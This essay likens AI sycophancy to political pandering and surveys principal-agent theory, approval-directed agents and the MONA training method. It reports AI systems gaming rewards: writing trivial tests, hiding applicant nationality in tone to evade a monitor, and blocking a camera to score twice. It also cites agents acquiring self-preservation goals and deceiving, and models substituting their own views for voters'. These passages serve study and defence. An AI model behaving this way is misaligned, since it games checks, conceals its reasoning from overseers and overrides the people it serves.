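A politician panders on purpose, to stay in office. A model may not want anything, but training can make it pander, much as selective breeding can make foxes tame without the foxes wanting to be. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that people bring their own values to a job, whereas an AI's objective comes from its developers. This is an advantage if the developers can find and fix a bad objective, since voters can't rewrite what an official wants. But an official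 with convictions will sometimes lose an election rather than abandon them, while training on approval alone weakens any tendency that lowers approval.

An AI may also end up with aims that nobody gave it, which would make it closer to a politician with a private agenda. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites recent evidence that AI agents acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive people.

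Voters judge several years of an official's decisions with one vote, while raters can judge every answer a model gives. This makes it easier to tell which answers people disliked. But raters often judge an answer before its consequences appear, and training uses so many ratings that a slight bias adds up. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them. The agreeing answer then scores about 0.2 higher. Under the idealized version of RLHF described earlier, very strong training (k = 10) would raise agreement from 20% of answers to 65%. In an election, a preference that slight on one issue among many would rarely change the result. Frequent ratings are therefore better than elections at correcting faults that people notice immediately, and worse at correcting harms that appear later.

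In an election, most of the people who vote also live with the result. With an AI, the rater, the user and the person affected may be three different people. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter threatening to evict a tenant, and a paid rater judges the letter. The rater has the advantage of no personal wish to hear that the landlord is right, but the tenant has no say. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected by a system have the least access to ways of correcting it. Better information wouldn't solve this problem, because the landlord may already know what the letter will do to the tenant.

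Voters who dislike one decision can only keep the official or choose another. A developer can change one habit and leave the rest alone, or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT‑4o. This is probably the greatest advantage AI has over politics, though it shrinks if a model behaves well during training to protect its other aims. But mistakes spread further with AI, because every copy of a model has the same faults, while officials differ in theirs.

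Finally, an official usually knows somewhat more than voters do, while an AI may come to know far more than the people who rate it. This makes pandering worse, because more knowledge is wasted when the AI tells people what they already believe, and people are less likely to discover that the answer was wrong. So as questions become harder to check, the pandering AI in the 100-question example gains the advantage over the truthful one.

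### Does the theory still apply when the agent is much smarter?

Economists call any case where one party acts for another a principal–agent problem. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI would become very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, such as profit or reported crime, and that people could gradually lose control over society's direction. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that the large literature on principal–agent problems does not support such fears. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely smart, yet the agents in their models typically gain only modest "agency rents", which are what an agent can keep beyond its ordinary pay because nobody can see everything it knows and does.

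Hanson asks readers to imagine a 12-year-old king or queen choosing advisers. It isn't obvious that the child would be worse off with smarter advisers. Critics replied with real cases, such as Edward V of England, who was 12 when his uncle and protector took the throne from him. But advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too, so such cases count against Hanson only if children lost their thrones more often than adults did.

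Carlier and Davidson (2020) concluded in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that this literature's findings transfer poorly to advanced AI.

The models rarely include a principal who is less capable than the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. Economists more often study the reverse case, in which a sophisticated company deals with a fallible worker or customer.

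Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask an AI to reverse ocean acidification. It finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model in which the principal already knows about this reaction leaves out the danger. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a disaster. He thinks economists have neglected such models because the conclusion follows so directly, and that nobody should read the literature as ruling out such disasters.

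Small changes in the models' assumptions can also reverse their results. And the models generally assume that someone can enforce a contract, which may not be possible with an AI more powerful than the courts and the police. Carlier and Davidson think people would soon stop using AIs that they couldn't hold to an agreement. But people might keep using them if the losses were small or hard to see, as they often are with flattery.

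The size of agency rents may be the wrong thing to focus on. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that people could become richer in absolute terms while AI systems gained a growing share of influence over the future. The serious losses would come later, if people and AI systems came into conflict.

Hanson replied that critics can say of any theory that its conclusions depend on its assumptions. Unpleasant surprises are common in ordinary business, so if models without them explained real agency problems badly, economists would have had good reason to add them. This is a fair point about ordinary business, where principals and agents have similar abilities, but it is weaker for AI because economists have had few cases to explain in which those abilities differ greatly.

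Others still find the framework useful. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economic theory and the law of agency to AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. This is compatible with Carlier and Davidson's view, since a theory can help people notice hidden information and conflicting aims without predicting how much harm these will do. Carlier and Davidson also think new models could help estimate how much AI systems will be able to keep for themselves.

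Their criticism affects some results about pandering more than others. Voters in Maskin and Tirole's model know both possible actions, the chance that each is right and what officials might want. People who rely on a far more capable AI may know none of this, so the exact level of feedback at which officials stop pandering probably won't carry over to AI. The criticism affects the example of 100 questions less, because that example assumes only that people approve of what they already believe and seldom learn that they were wrong.

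### When approval restrains a bad agent

Approval-seeking can be the safer choice when an AI's own aims may be bad, because an AI that ignores approval will act on those aims. Officials with bad aims can do less harm when they have to please voters, and the same could be true of AI.

Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions. If it seeks approval, it follows popular opinion and gets 30 wrong, each doing 1 point of damage. If it acts on its own judgment, it gets all 100 right, unless its aims are harmful, in which case it does 1,000 points of damage. If there is a 5% chance that its aims are harmful, acting on its own judgment does 50 points of damage on average, compared with 30 for seeking approval. Acting on its own judgment is better only if that chance is below 3%. If popular opinion were right 95 times in 100, the chance would have to be below 0.5%.

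Approval-seeking is safer when the AI's aims are uncertain, the worst outcome is very bad, and people are usually right. People must also be able to recognize the worst outcome as bad before it happens. If they can't, an AI that seeks their approval may do the same damage and hide it.

In 2014 Christiano proposed a design meant to keep the restraint while reducing the incentive to deceive. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It would have less reason to manipulate the overseer than an AI that maximizes future ratings, because it chooses actions by how the overseer would rate them now.

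Such an agent should also defer to people even when it thinks it knows better. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers an AI that could learn what its user wants by taking the user's brain apart. This might be an excellent way to gather information, but the AI would need little intelligence to predict that the user would object.

The design also tends to fail less badly than an AI with a fixed goal. If the overseer is careless, the AI will probably be careless too, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to stop people from correcting it. But the AI acts only on plans that look good to both it and its overseer, so it can't use knowledge that the overseer wouldn't accept.

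Ratings must also reflect how much is at stake. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the AI drives across. If the overseer instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.999, because it wastes only a few minutes, the detour has the higher expected rating and the AI takes it.

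An AI that searches through enough actions may still find one whose description fools the overseer. Christiano proposes keeping the overseer somewhat more capable than the AI, with help from other AI systems, and improving both together. The method therefore depends on the overseer remaining more capable as the AI improves.

### Approval before the results are in

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes several steps to earn a high score in a way the designer wouldn't want.

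Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to maximize

reward now + all expected later rewards.

MONA chooses it to maximize

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

For example, suppose an AI first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer scores correct tests 0.8 whether they are thorough or trivial. The program would pass 60% of thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the overseer's score, so it favors trivial tests, which earn 1.8 in total, over thorough ones, which earn 1.4. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is only the overseer's 0.8, so the AI has no reason to make them easier.

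Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After ordinary training, the model wrote correct but overly simple tests and scored well on them, while its programs did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. After training with MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs were better.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with more doubt, then used the difference to decide.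 When trained with MONA, the model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

The monitor probably didn't cause the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention it. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding the final decision can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, but it doesn't show that monitoring drives the model to do so.

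In a third experiment, an agent on a simple grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the published data and a new test.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
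| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath's learned overseer was a program that predicted whether an action would lead to good behavior or cheating. The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task may not have learned enough to cheat. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original work, and thinks too little training is the likely reason it rarely completed the task.

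MONA works only if the overseer judges whether a step looks sensible and doesn't wait to see whether it succeeded. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment by using the final decision of an unchanging copy of the model as the approval score. The hidden signals returned, because the copy responded to the tone of the rewritten application. A prediction market on the result could fail in the same way. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score without ever mentioning the reason.

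This is compatible with the evidence that people rate a shopping chatbot more accurately once they know how their purchase turned out, because the two methods address different problems. The chatbot could mislead customers within a single conversation, but nothing it said could change whether a television was 8K. The loan model could influence the decision that people used to judge it. Results are a good basis for approval unless the agent can tamper with how people measure them, in which case foresight is safer. Farquhar and colleagues discuss rating by results and consider foresight safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

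MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because an agent can flatter its overseer in a single step. It can still gain approval by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. Training on the overseer's foresight also teaches the agent to do what the overseer believes is best, even when the overseer is wrong, so it causes some of the same harm as pandering. The harm is greatest when people can't yet understand a good idea. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

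### Who may say that people are wrong about their own good?

Even a trustworthy AI has to decide whether to follow people's opinions or its own judgment. Political theorists have long asked the same question about representatives. A delegate does what constituents want, while a trustee does what the trustee thinks is best for them. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

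The case for a trustee is that people consult someone who knows more than they do to benefit from what that person knows. A delegate fails people whenever they are misinformed, for example about whether two medicines are safe together.

The case for a delegate doesn't require people to be well informed. When an AI says it knows someone's interests better than they do, they often can't check the claim, and a manipulative AI would say the same. People also know things about their own lives that they never type into a chatbot, and they have to live with the result. Burke's voters could at least remove him. If millions of people rely on the same AI, a mistaken view of the good life could steer them all in the same direction, and they might never notice.

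*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the delegate and trustee roles in an experiment with four AI models and 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, each model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how voting yes or no would affect the person in the short and long term, then chose the option with the higher weighted total.

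When the trustee gave most weight to the long term, it agreed with experts more often. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on issues where experts disagree, the trustee moved toward the model's own opinion.

| Model | Delegate's votes that matched the model's own view | Trustee's votes that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
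| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The votes of Republican and low-income voters changed most.

Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed decisions on settled questions and bias on contested ones. Their results could also mean that the models simply voted for their own opinions. The models already shared the experts' view on every issue where experts agreed, so voting that way would have produced both shifts. The experiment couldn't measure whether anyone would have been better off, because the voters were invented.

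The political theorist Hanna Pitkin took a position between the two in a 1967 book on representation. She argued that representatives should act in people's interests, but shouldn't go against their wishes for long unless they can give a good reason. An AI can follow this advice by telling people the unwelcome truth and leaving the decision to them. If someone wants to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, it can explain how they might lose the money, then help with the paperwork if they still want to go ahead. OpenAI's written rules take much the same approach to the user who is about to send an angry email.

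Having the AI explain the risk and let the person decide preserves most of what each side values. The person benefits from the AI's knowledge, and the AI doesn't need to know how much a friendship or a dream is worth to them. This works best when the disagreement is about facts, because someone who understands the risk can weigh it by their own values.

The comparison also suggests that training should evaluate an AI's help and its warnings separately. A user's approval is a good guide to what the AI should do for them, but a poor guide to whether its warnings are accurate. If the same approval rewards both, the AI may learn to soften its warnings until nobody minds them. Someone other than the user has to judge whether the warnings were accurate, or they have to be checked against the facts later.

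Even an accurate warning can steer people, because the AI chooses which facts to mention and in what order. An AI that handles someone's email and shopping also makes too many small decisions to explain each one, so it has to use its own judgment for most and recognize the few the person would want to make. And leaving the decision to the user protects only the user, since the landlord can hear every argument against the eviction letter and still send it to the tenant.
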